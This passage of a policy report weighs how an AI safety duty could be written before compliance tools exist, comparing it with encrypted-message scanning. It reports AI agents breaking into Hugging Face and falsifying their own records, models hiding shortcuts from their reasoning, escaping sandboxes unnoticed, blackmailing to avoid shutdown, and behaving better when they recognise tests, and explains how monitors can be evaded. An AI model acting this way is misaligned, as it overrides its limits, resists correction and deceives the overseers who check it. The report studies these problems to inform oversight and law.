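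Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. The July version clarifies how the threshold applies if AI speeds up research while other sources of progress dry up. If the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but AI kept it constant, then AI would have doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise have been. The threshold would still not be met, because progress would not be accelerating. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize", which suggests that lawmakers would also struggle to write such a threshold into law.

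Other changes in 2026 strengthened the policy a little. In April Anthropic stated that it might pause even where it had not promised to, and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, request outside reviews. The rewrite had also introduced regular risk reports and a list of dated safety goals, which are a voluntary kind of development duty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe one goal set in February with "moderate confidence". By 1 January 2027, the company's own testers were to become at least as good at getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic reported that it had met this goal on 6 October. This is modest evidence that a dated goal can work, since Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself. Another goal is a policy framework on the pace of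 AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Some smaller promises to stop are easier to keep. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then introduced monitoring that alerts its staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that the system automatically pauses the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic has a similar tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. These companies can deliver the pause, but it protects people only from behaviour that the monitoring detects.

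The companies disagree about who should decide on a larger pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules. An agreement among companies alone would awkwardly resemble the Californian carmakers' common timetable, even if it were meant to make AI safer.

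Anthropic has still slowed its work since it dropped its promise. Amodei announced in the November essay that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, or how well it behaves as people intend. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

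Amodei presented these steps as voluntary. The policy may have played some part, because the *Financial Times* had reported earlier in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). A six-week delay is a real disadvantage in a race where, Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, but the company itself will judge when its safeguards are ready.

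## How far are AI oversight and verification from what a legal duty would need?

AI oversight already catches a good deal of misconduct, but nobody can yet show that it would catch nearly all. Developers can read much of what a model writes while it reasons, detect some cheating from its internal activity and switch off agents on their own computers. But reading the reasoning, one of the most useful of these methods, became less reliable during 2026. AI verification is further behind, because outsiders can estimate how much computing a known site could have done but have few ways to check what the computing was for.

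A strict duty needs more than a useful tool, because a regulator has to be able to tell whether a company has complied, and that result has to hold once people are using the model.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Advanced models usually work through a hard task in writing before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is often surprisingly explicit about what the model plans to do. A second model can read it and alert a person if the first seems to be planning something forbidden. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) tested this on coding tasks where a model could cheat. It found that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions, and that a weaker model could monitor a stronger one. The second finding is encouraging because human overseers will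 often be weaker than the models they oversee.

The method works best when a model has to write its plans down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how difficult a maths problem can be before a model needs written working to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without it that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The previous best among models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rougher figure of 15 to 40 minutes across a wider set of tasks. The same researchers had earlier used data up to April 2026 to predict that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

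Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' lack of control as reassuring. By September, OpenAI was warning of a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow Astra's reasoning, as The Stack reported. AISI found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, links better basic training to more silent reasoning, and later stages of training to more control over the text.

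Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to hide something. OpenAI has seen no sign of Astra concealing reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. An agent working for a whole day probably still has to write a lot down.

A model can also learn to stop mentioning its misconduct while continuing to commit it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts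 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone judging by the reasoning alone would have seen mentions fall from 89 to 80 and thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. This was one small run, not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over. But a law that fined companies for what their models write in their reasoning could easily create the same pressure.

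The written record also has to be genuine. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two staff from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. The transcripts were very informative, and show agents joining the attack although they recognised it was outside their task. But the agents had looked for ways to falsify their records. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale.

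To pass, a monitor might have to catch 99% of the misconduct that independent testers planted in realistic tasks, while wrongly flagging no more than one innocent task in 10,000. The company would also have to show that it had not trained the model to make its reasoning look good, and repeat the test for every new model. If one task in 100,000 involved serious misconduct, then by the formula for message scanners only about 9% of this monitor's alarms would be correct. A large developer could probably cope with that many false alarms. It would be harder to establish that any monitor catches 99% of misconduct. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

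### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies the numbers inside a model as it works, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes. One practical tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers. Suppose a model produced only three numbers at each step. A probe might multiply them by 0.5, 1 and 0.2 and add the results to get a score, which researchers had found was above 0.5 when the model was cheating. If the numbers were 2, −1 and 3, the score would be 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6, and the probe would raise an alarm. Real models produce many thousands of numbers, but a simple probe works in much the same way.

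Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The company, which sells interpretability tools, built probes that detect the signal efficiently enough to use at scale. OpenAI already uses probes as the bottom layer of its internal monitoring system. The layers above are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond at the end, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

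A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect. If a probe for cheating detects nothing, the model may still be deceiving someone for another reason. The AISI report *Loss of Oversight*, published in May, says experts disagree about how far models use concepts that people don't share, and how much this matters. If such concepts are common, researchers may not know what to train a probe to detect.

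Blind tests would be more convincing. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had only an ordinary customer's access, failed. A legal test could work the same way with dozens of models, some of them harmless, and objectives chosen by someone other than the developer. A team that found nearly all the objectives, with few false alarms, would have shown that its methods work on planted objectives, though ones that arise by accident might be harder to find.

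### Stopping an agent in time

A developer can end a program on its own computers without the program's cooperation. The difficulty is noticing the problem in time and stopping every copy. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI case in which the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began. OpenAI has since introduced an automatic pause when nobody resolves an alert within 30 minutes, which should help in similar cases.

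In the Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been exchanging messages for more than two days before the attack began. About 1,200 of them sent over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, so halting a single agent would hardly have mattered. In two and a half hours, 700 agents can do 1,750 hours of work, which is most of a year's work for one person.

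AISI has also measured how often models can leave a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, without setting off an alarm. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so its success rate across all runs was about 16%. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. According to 凤凰网, the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps. This was a stress test, not a forecast, but it suggests that a stop button is of limited use if nobody knows when to press it. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) makes the same argument about this year's incidents.

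Models may also resist being stopped. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that, in their experiments the previous year, models from several companies would blackmail a fictional user to avoid being shut down. A reliable way to stop an agent therefore can't depend on the agent's consent or run through any system the agent can change.

Of the four capabilities, this one is closest to something a regulator could test. Inspectors could start an unannounced drill, in which some agents in a large group are made to misbehave, and measure how long the developer takes to stop them all. A law could set the limit at five minutes or five hours. But the drill would cover only computers that the developer controls. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) describes incidents this year in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached outside systems. Stopping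 an agent doesn't undo what it has already done there, and no developer can recall a model that people have downloaded.

### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a law required agents to commit serious misconduct in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and made the company show this with 95% confidence. Testers give the agent n independent tasks. If its failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failure at all would be 0.9999 multiplied by itself n times. The testers need enough tasks to bring that chance down to 5%:

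n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

So about 30,000 tasks without a failure would be enough. (This is approximately 3 divided by the failure rate the testers want to rule out.) If the agent failed once, the testers would need about 47,000 tasks in total to support the same claim.

An agent can be safer than the law requires and still be likely to fail the test. With a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the legal limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a rate of about 1 in 285,000. And the legal limit isn't very strict, since an agent that did a million tasks a day could fail almost 100 times a day and still meet it.

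Large developers could run 30,000 trials. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the July attack. Writing enough different tasks is much harder. If testers made 100 small variations on each of 300 scenarios, and the agent always behaved the same way within a scenario, they would in effect have 300 trials, which would support a claim of only about 1 in 100.

Someone also has to judge every result correctly. Each transcript was extremely long, so METR's investigators had to hand much of their reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. If the judge notices only half of the failures, the company needs about 60,000 apparently clean trials instead of 30,000, and it has to know that the judge misses half.

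### When the model recognises the test

All of this assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. Suppose it recognises 90% of the 30,000 trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 3,000 are evidence of its normal behaviour, and they support a claim of about 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every trial as a test, no number of trials can show how it normally behaves.

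It is no longer rare for models to recognise that they are being tested. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions opened with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

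Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did, and a false description of the aim moved the results in the opposite direction. This may fit peralice's result, because the sentence added in that experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

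A test score that is too high or too low is a problem for a regulator, because nobody can correct it without knowing how real behaviour differs from it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accepts that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

A company could instead measure failures in real use. A service that handled a million tasks a day would get through 30,000 in about 43 minutes. But the company would have to find the failures with its own monitors, whose detection rate is uncertain, and the public would bear the harm from any failures in the meantime. That might be acceptable for minor misconduct, but it isn't for a catastrophe.

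### Checking a training run from outside

The total amount of computing is the easier half of the problem. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that speed for 30 days would perform:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10^25 operations

That is about the amount of training computation above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. An outsider who knows how many chips a site has can therefore work out the most computation it could have done. Sales records, electricity use and satellite photographs help outsiders count the chips, though a developer could split a training run between several sites.

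None of this shows what the chips were doing. The same hardware can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run experiments. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat short stretches of the run to check that the results matched the fingerprints.

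Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a developer had secretly used 1% of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip used in that run, by the same arithmetic as for the 30,000 trials. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so the scheme also needs a reliable register of who owns which chips.

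In recent papers, researchers are fairly hopeful that countries could verify AI agreements in principle, but cautious about the equipment. Ben Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concluded that countries could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), described six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Countries could eventually combine the layers so that one failure wouldn't make the whole system fail. But many of the technologies did not exist yet, or nobody had tested them against a determined opponent.

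Some components are available. Recent AI chips, like the secure enclaves described earlier, can sign a statement about the software they are running. But a government checking a rival would need to trust the chip's maker and be sure that nobody had tampered with the chip. It would also have to carry out the check without learning the rival's trade secrets, or the rival would not agree to it.

For now, outsiders mostly see what a developer lets them see. METR's investigation is an unusually good example, but it still depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice and gave them broader data after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR reported that no redactions mattered to its conclusions except where noted. METR admitted it had kept in mind that its report might discourage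 other companies from inviting investigators. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs taught the behaviour, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Verification would pass here if inspectors could detect any undeclared training run above a set size with, say, 95% probability within a month, even if the developer was trying to hide it. Inspectors could start by counting chips at known sites, but the rest would require a law giving them a right of entry and devices that someone would still have to build.

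### Will the gaps close soon?

Optimists think developers can train models to be easier to oversee. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. Monitoring improved in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons. Baker, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found a simpler way to improve monitoring, which is to ask the model follow-up questions and show the monitor its reasoning about those too. Many of the experts consulted for *Loss of Oversight* thought that, with enough effort, training for oversight could become one of the main methods. Most approaches are still at an early stage, and the experts disagreed about whether the training would still work outside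 tests.

Models may also be misbehaving less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news if it holds in ordinary use, but peralice's experiment suggests that some of the improvement could come from models recognising tests. Rein offers separate reassurance that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers.

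Sceptics doubt that better monitors will be enough. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that is rewarded for finishing a task and penalised if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose obeying the rule earns 4 points on average, breaking it earns 10, and getting caught subtracts 20. The agent then scores higher on average by breaking the rule whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%. More training can make the agent better at avoiding the monitor, which lowers that chance further. A better monitor helps, but in Baum's view it only continues a contest that people might not be able to risk losing even once.

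Some of the people who have worked on these systems are worried too. When Astra came out, The Stack quoted Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that monitoring models' reasoning "has no good substitute now". In September, OpenAI said it doubted the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

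Bakker and Anwar's results show that declines in oversight can be reversed, at least in small experiments, but not that developers will reverse them as fast as new models cause them. Lawmakers therefore can't assume that oversight, once feasible, will stay feasible. The same monitor might pass a legal test on one model and fail it on the next.

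## Is AI safety like message scanning in the ways that matter?

AI safety and message scanning pose the same basic problem for legislators, who must decide what to require before anyone can show that it works, and the companies that would bear the duty hold much of the evidence. But AI developers mostly want to be able to control their models, while the best-known messaging companies would reject even a perfect scanner. The risks of waiting also differ, and it is harder to tell whether AI oversight is good enough than whether a scanner is. On balance, these differences make waiting harder to defend for AI than for scanning, but they also make a strict AI duty harder to write.

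### An encryption argument applied to AI

Few writers have directly compared AI safety with message scanning. The commentator guillermopower, in *You Cannot Ban Math, Software, or Physics*, compares the British campaign against end-to-end encryption with an order the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. The government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

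The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says the order reportedly followed warnings that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take Fable offline. Anthropic suspected that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was "not currently possible for any model provider".

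According to guillermopower, both governments demanded the impossible. The proposed remedy is an independent body that, before any rule became law, would rate whether it could work, how hard it would be to follow and what damage it would do.

The comparison is fair for a rule that tolerates no jailbreaks at all. But Sacks described a request to fix one jailbreak, and Anthropic restored access within weeks, after adding safeguards. The rating body might also have rejected some useful laws, such as the 1970 requirement to cut car emissions by 90%, which it would have had to rate poorly for feasibility.

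In *When tech says ‘no’*, Evans argues that an industry rejecting a rule may mean that it dislikes the rule, that the rule would do serious damage, or that nobody could comply. Evans thinks encryption that only the right spies can break is impossible. Evans does not discuss AI, but the distinction is useful there too. Publishing a safety plan is a nuisance at worst, a slow approval process might do real damage, and nobody can guarantee a model against every jailbreak. Companies can object to all three in much the same words, so legislators have to find out which objection a company is making.

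### Would everyone welcome success?

Message scanning intrudes on privacy even when it works perfectly, because reporting a match reveals to someone else what a user sent. A perfect AI oversight tool would show developers what their own agents were planning, and hardly anyone thinks the agents should be able to keep that secret.

The difference is smaller when an agent handles private information. An agent that sorts someone's medical bills may mention their illnesses in its reasoning, and anyone who reads the reasoning learns about those illnesses. The developer often processes that information anyway. But *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) considers AI assistants that work with encrypted messages, and warns that their access to the messages could be used to "track and target users". Checking whether such an assistant behaves properly might also require reading the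 messages, which would raise the same conflict as scanning them.

The conflict is sharper for AI verification, because some proposals would build monitoring into chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency designed in the 1990s with a backdoor for listening to encrypted calls. As guillermopower recounts, the cryptographer Matt Blaze soon found a way to defeat it. The chip used a 16-bit code to check the data that gave the authorities access. The code had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could keep trying false data until the chip accepted it, which would shut the authorities out while the encryption still worked.

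*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly objects that chips that examine the computations running on them would at the least contain "a government-mandated security vulnerability", and at worst would let the government watch all AI computing on them. This is a strong argument against inspecting what customers do, but a weaker one against the training fingerprints that Shavit proposed, which reveal much less and would come from large data centres, not from everyone's phone.

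The worry about power is harder to dismiss. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports warnings that oppressive governments could misuse registers of AI chips. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the US administration was regularly preventing the release of advanced models "based on unspecified criteria". An AI system that always obeys also gives more power to whoever commands it.

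Better institutions could reduce this danger. In *Locked Down*, Leicht wants to divide power over AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and third parties. Dividing control of a scanner's target list would help in the same way, but a reporting scanner would still disclose private messages to someone.

### What customers pay for

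WhatsApp and Signal attract users by being unable to read their messages, so a scanner makes their product worse. AI developers have the opposite incentive, because few businesses will give an agent access to their accounts if nobody can control it. AEI, a free-market think tank, argued against New York's RAISE Act partly on this ground. It said leading companies were already developing content filters, human oversight and real-time monitoring, and that the market was "outpacing the regulatory framework". In the earlier incentive model, a company develops the technology if the private benefit is large enough, even if doing so triggers a duty.

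But customers pay mainly for safeguards that protect them. A business will pay to stop an agent from deleting its database. It gains little from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital, and it may lose if that safeguard blocks legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that many of Fable's users complained that its safeguards were too broad. Customers also rarely see whether a model that behaves well in tests behaves well outside them, so they can't easily reward the developer if it does.

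Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* argues that competition makes this worse, because a race to market punishes companies for being reasonable. Anthropic built the unpopular safeguards anyway and later delayed a training run, so companies do sometimes resist this pressure. The incentive to delay safeguards is therefore weaker in AI overall, but it remains for those that protect people other than the customer, which are the ones that most need a law.

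The two industries are also likely to mislead regulators in different ways, because a messaging company benefits if people believe that safe scanning is impossible, while an AI developer benefits if people believe that its model is already safe. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) treats both encryption and AI alignment techniques as technologies that companies can use to shape or avoid regulation. According to the paper, AI companies' safety work can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. That is a good reason to check companies' claims, but a technology that benefits its maker can also protect people, as encryption does.

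### Building it from outside

A supplier needs WhatsApp's help only to show that its scanner works safely inside the app, but someone building a probe needs access to the model's internal activity from the start, which developers of closed models generally don't share. In the 2025 test with a hidden objective, the only team that failed was the one with just an ordinary customer's access.

Outsiders can study models that anyone can download, and many of their methods will probably work on closed models too. But a probe trained on one model usually has to be retrained for another, because the two models' internal numbers represent different things. So the developer of a closed model still has to cooperate, and has to do so again for each new model.

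A market for outside checks is beginning to form. In early September California passed a law that creates a framework for "Independent Verification Organizations", which can test advanced models before release. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, expects such laws to become outdated almost immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a related weakness in OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework. It gave much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that everything else depended on.

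The EPA could compare carmakers' claims in 1972 with their suppliers' test results. An AI regulator will have fewer independent results, so it will depend more on what developers choose to show it.

### What waiting costs

Child abuse is happening now, and the authorities can count some of the children they help. Lancaster University's *Does the Online Safety Act violate privacy too harshly over security concerns?* cites Home Office figures of 800 arrests and 1,200 children safeguarded each month, which it attributes to companies' scanning. If encryption prevented a tenth of that protection, about 120 children a month would go without help, or 4,320 over three years.

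The tenth is only a guess, and scanning is not the only way to help these children. Ross Anderson argued for investing in police, social workers and teachers instead, according to Computer Weekly's *Protecting children by scanning encrypted messages is ‘magical thinking’, says Cambridge professor*.

The harm from waiting is much less certain for AI. A California Assembly paper described the risks of the most advanced models as "speculative and remote" for now, but potentially catastrophic or even existential. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that agents can escape a developer's control, though it provides little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

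Suppose an AI duty would cost £1 billion a year, a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion, and the duty would remove the extra risk that comes from waiting. Waiting a year would then be the worse choice if it raised the chance of catastrophe by more than one in a thousand. Nobody can say whether the true increase is closer to one in a hundred, which would make waiting cost ten times as much as the duty, or one in 100,000, which would make it cost a hundredth as much.

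ICLE, another free-market think tank, argues that waiting has "option value" because legislators can learn more before imposing irreversible costs. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that delaying a useful technology can lead to deaths, and that introducing driverless cars sooner would have saved many lives. These drawbacks are real, but a catastrophe would also be irreversible, so the option-value argument can support acting early too.

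Waiting to scan messages lets a known harm continue, while scanning now carries an uncertain risk that is hard to undo, because a government that has put scanners on everyone's phone may later use them for something else. For AI, the situation is roughly reversed, because regulating early brings the more predictable burdens, such as testing and delayed products, while the catastrophic risk comes mainly from waiting. A cautious person could therefore consistently want to wait for better scanners but regulate AI early.

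### Scoring a detector and scoring a model

A supplier can test an image detector on thousands of pictures that people have labelled and count its mistakes. For AI, even the people who made the June order necessary could not agree on what had happened. Ma (2026) reported in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* that the head of one cybersecurity company denied that the researchers had found a jailbreak.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes a deferral clause that depends on a test score. Under its "automatability triggers", an AI law takes effect only once an AI tool can do much of the work of complying with it. The paper's example is a law against the unauthorised export of models that cost more than $10 million to train and that make an untrained person 50% more likely to engineer a pathogen successfully, or halve the cost of doing so. The law would start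 one month after the US commerce secretary found a tool that could identify such models. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and cost no more than $10,000 per model.

This is much clearer than "technically feasible", but showing that a tool had passed would be hard. By the arithmetic used earlier for AI agents, testers would have to run the tool on about 300 dangerous models without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them. Nobody has 300 independent models known to be that dangerous, and human experts need a long time to determine whether even one model is.

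Fortune (2026) published an argument that regulators testing general systems would also have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools built after they certified the model. Image detectors have to cope with new apps and pictures too, but their task stays the same.

Inspectors could time how quickly a developer stops a group of agents, but they could not use a score to settle whether a scanner makes private messaging unacceptably less secure. However, the Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2024) suggested that scanning should not count as feasible if it produces more errors than the police can process. A regulator could apply the same limit to an AI monitor and the staff who answer its alarms.

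### Leaving the country

Signal and WhatsApp threatened to leave the UK, and in 2023 the head of OpenAI said it might leave the EU. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites that threat among the arguments companies use against regulation. OpenAI stayed, which is a reason not to believe every such threat.

If WhatsApp left Britain, offenders might move to another app, but Ofcom would no longer have to deal with abuse on WhatsApp there. But an AI developer that stopped selling in Britain could still train a dangerous model abroad, and its AI agents could still attack British computers. A national law can therefore govern how people use AI more easily than what anyone builds. Koonin makes this distinction and concludes that no country alone can limit which AI capabilities exist.

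The United States has more influence over developers than Britain does, but that influence is still limited. According to guillermopower, the Chinese company Zhipu reported sixteen days after the June order that its latest model came close to Mythos at finding software bugs. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a scenario in which American rules drive researchers to the countries least concerned about alignment. Abiri replies that China regulates AI too, since Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it. That is only partly reassuring, because the Chinese tests described earlier deal largely with a model's answers, and a developer could pass them without being able to control its agents.

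Message scanning and AI safety rules also affect other countries differently. A British scanner could expose the messages of foreigners who write to British users, whereas stricter British control of AI agents would make foreigners safer. Other governments have a reason to object to the scanner, but they may be tempted to benefit from Britain's limits on AI without accepting the same limits themselves.

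### Should the law force the technology?

Several proposals for AI law amount to technology-forcing, though they don't use the term. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would require companies to show that a dangerous system's risks were below a regulator's thresholds before they built or deployed it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that this burden of proof could make developers compete to invent better safety techniques. But according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

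Abiri draws most heavily on the environmental record, citing an analysis of 58 studies and crediting California's zero-emission rule, which Hart considered overreach, with starting the shift to electric cars. But most of Abiri's evidence is about whether regulation slows innovation, so it can show that AI rules needn't ruin developers, but not that a rule would produce a reliable test for deception. Abiri also accepts that bad rules do harm, citing American banking regulation that added more than $50 billion a year to costs.

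*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the opposite view, that however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it". ICLE would rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while researchers gather evidence. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* prefers incentives for safety work, and notes that organisations such as nuclear plants and aircraft carriers can develop a safety culture before regulators require one. These approaches do not require the impossible, but they offer little protection against a developer that ignores the incentives and causes a disaster before anyone can sue.

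There is a good argument for a position in between. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* points out that even if today's safety tests were worthless, legislators could require companies to analyse risks and report what they found. Legislators would need those reports to write better rules later. This duty would reduce the developers' advantage in knowing what is possible, without forcing anyone to invent anything.

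O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are on opposite sides of the wider debate about AI regulation, think their triggers would encourage the invention of compliance tools by promising a market for them. That should work for independent suppliers, but a developer that disliked the law would have a reason to deny them the access they need. O'Keefe and Frazier also admit that a trigger could come too late if dangerous capabilities arrived before the tools.

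### Which lessons carry over

A law requiring "controllable" AI would have almost the same problem that the UK had with the word "feasible". Ministers never settled whether feasible scanning had to leave encryption intact. People could similarly disagree about whether a model is controllable if its developer can switch it off, or only if the developer would also notice in time that it needed to be switched off.

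Ofcom's slow preparations are another warning. The government took nearly three years to publish accuracy standards for a fairly well understood kind of software. *Radical Optionality* argues that building the capacity to govern transformative AI will also take years, and that governments therefore need to start before the technology arrives. An order to try would be just as hard to enforce in AI, because the regulator would have as much trouble as Ofcom telling whether a company failed because the problem was hard or because it made only a half-hearted effort.

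The case for waiting mostly does not apply to AI safety. Encrypted messaging works much as it did in 2023, so Ofcom has been waiting for better tools to deal with a fairly stable problem. AI models have become far more capable in the same three years, so the safety problem keeps changing.

Ofcom's way of choosing whom to regulate also suits message scanning better than AI safety. Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must consider how common the illegal content is on the service, but a regulator has no past cases to consider for an AI catastrophe that has never happened. A notice to one messaging company could also protect children on that service whatever its competitors did, whereas stopping one developer from building a dangerous model does little good if another builds it a few months later.

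## How could an AI safety duty be written before the means of complying exist?

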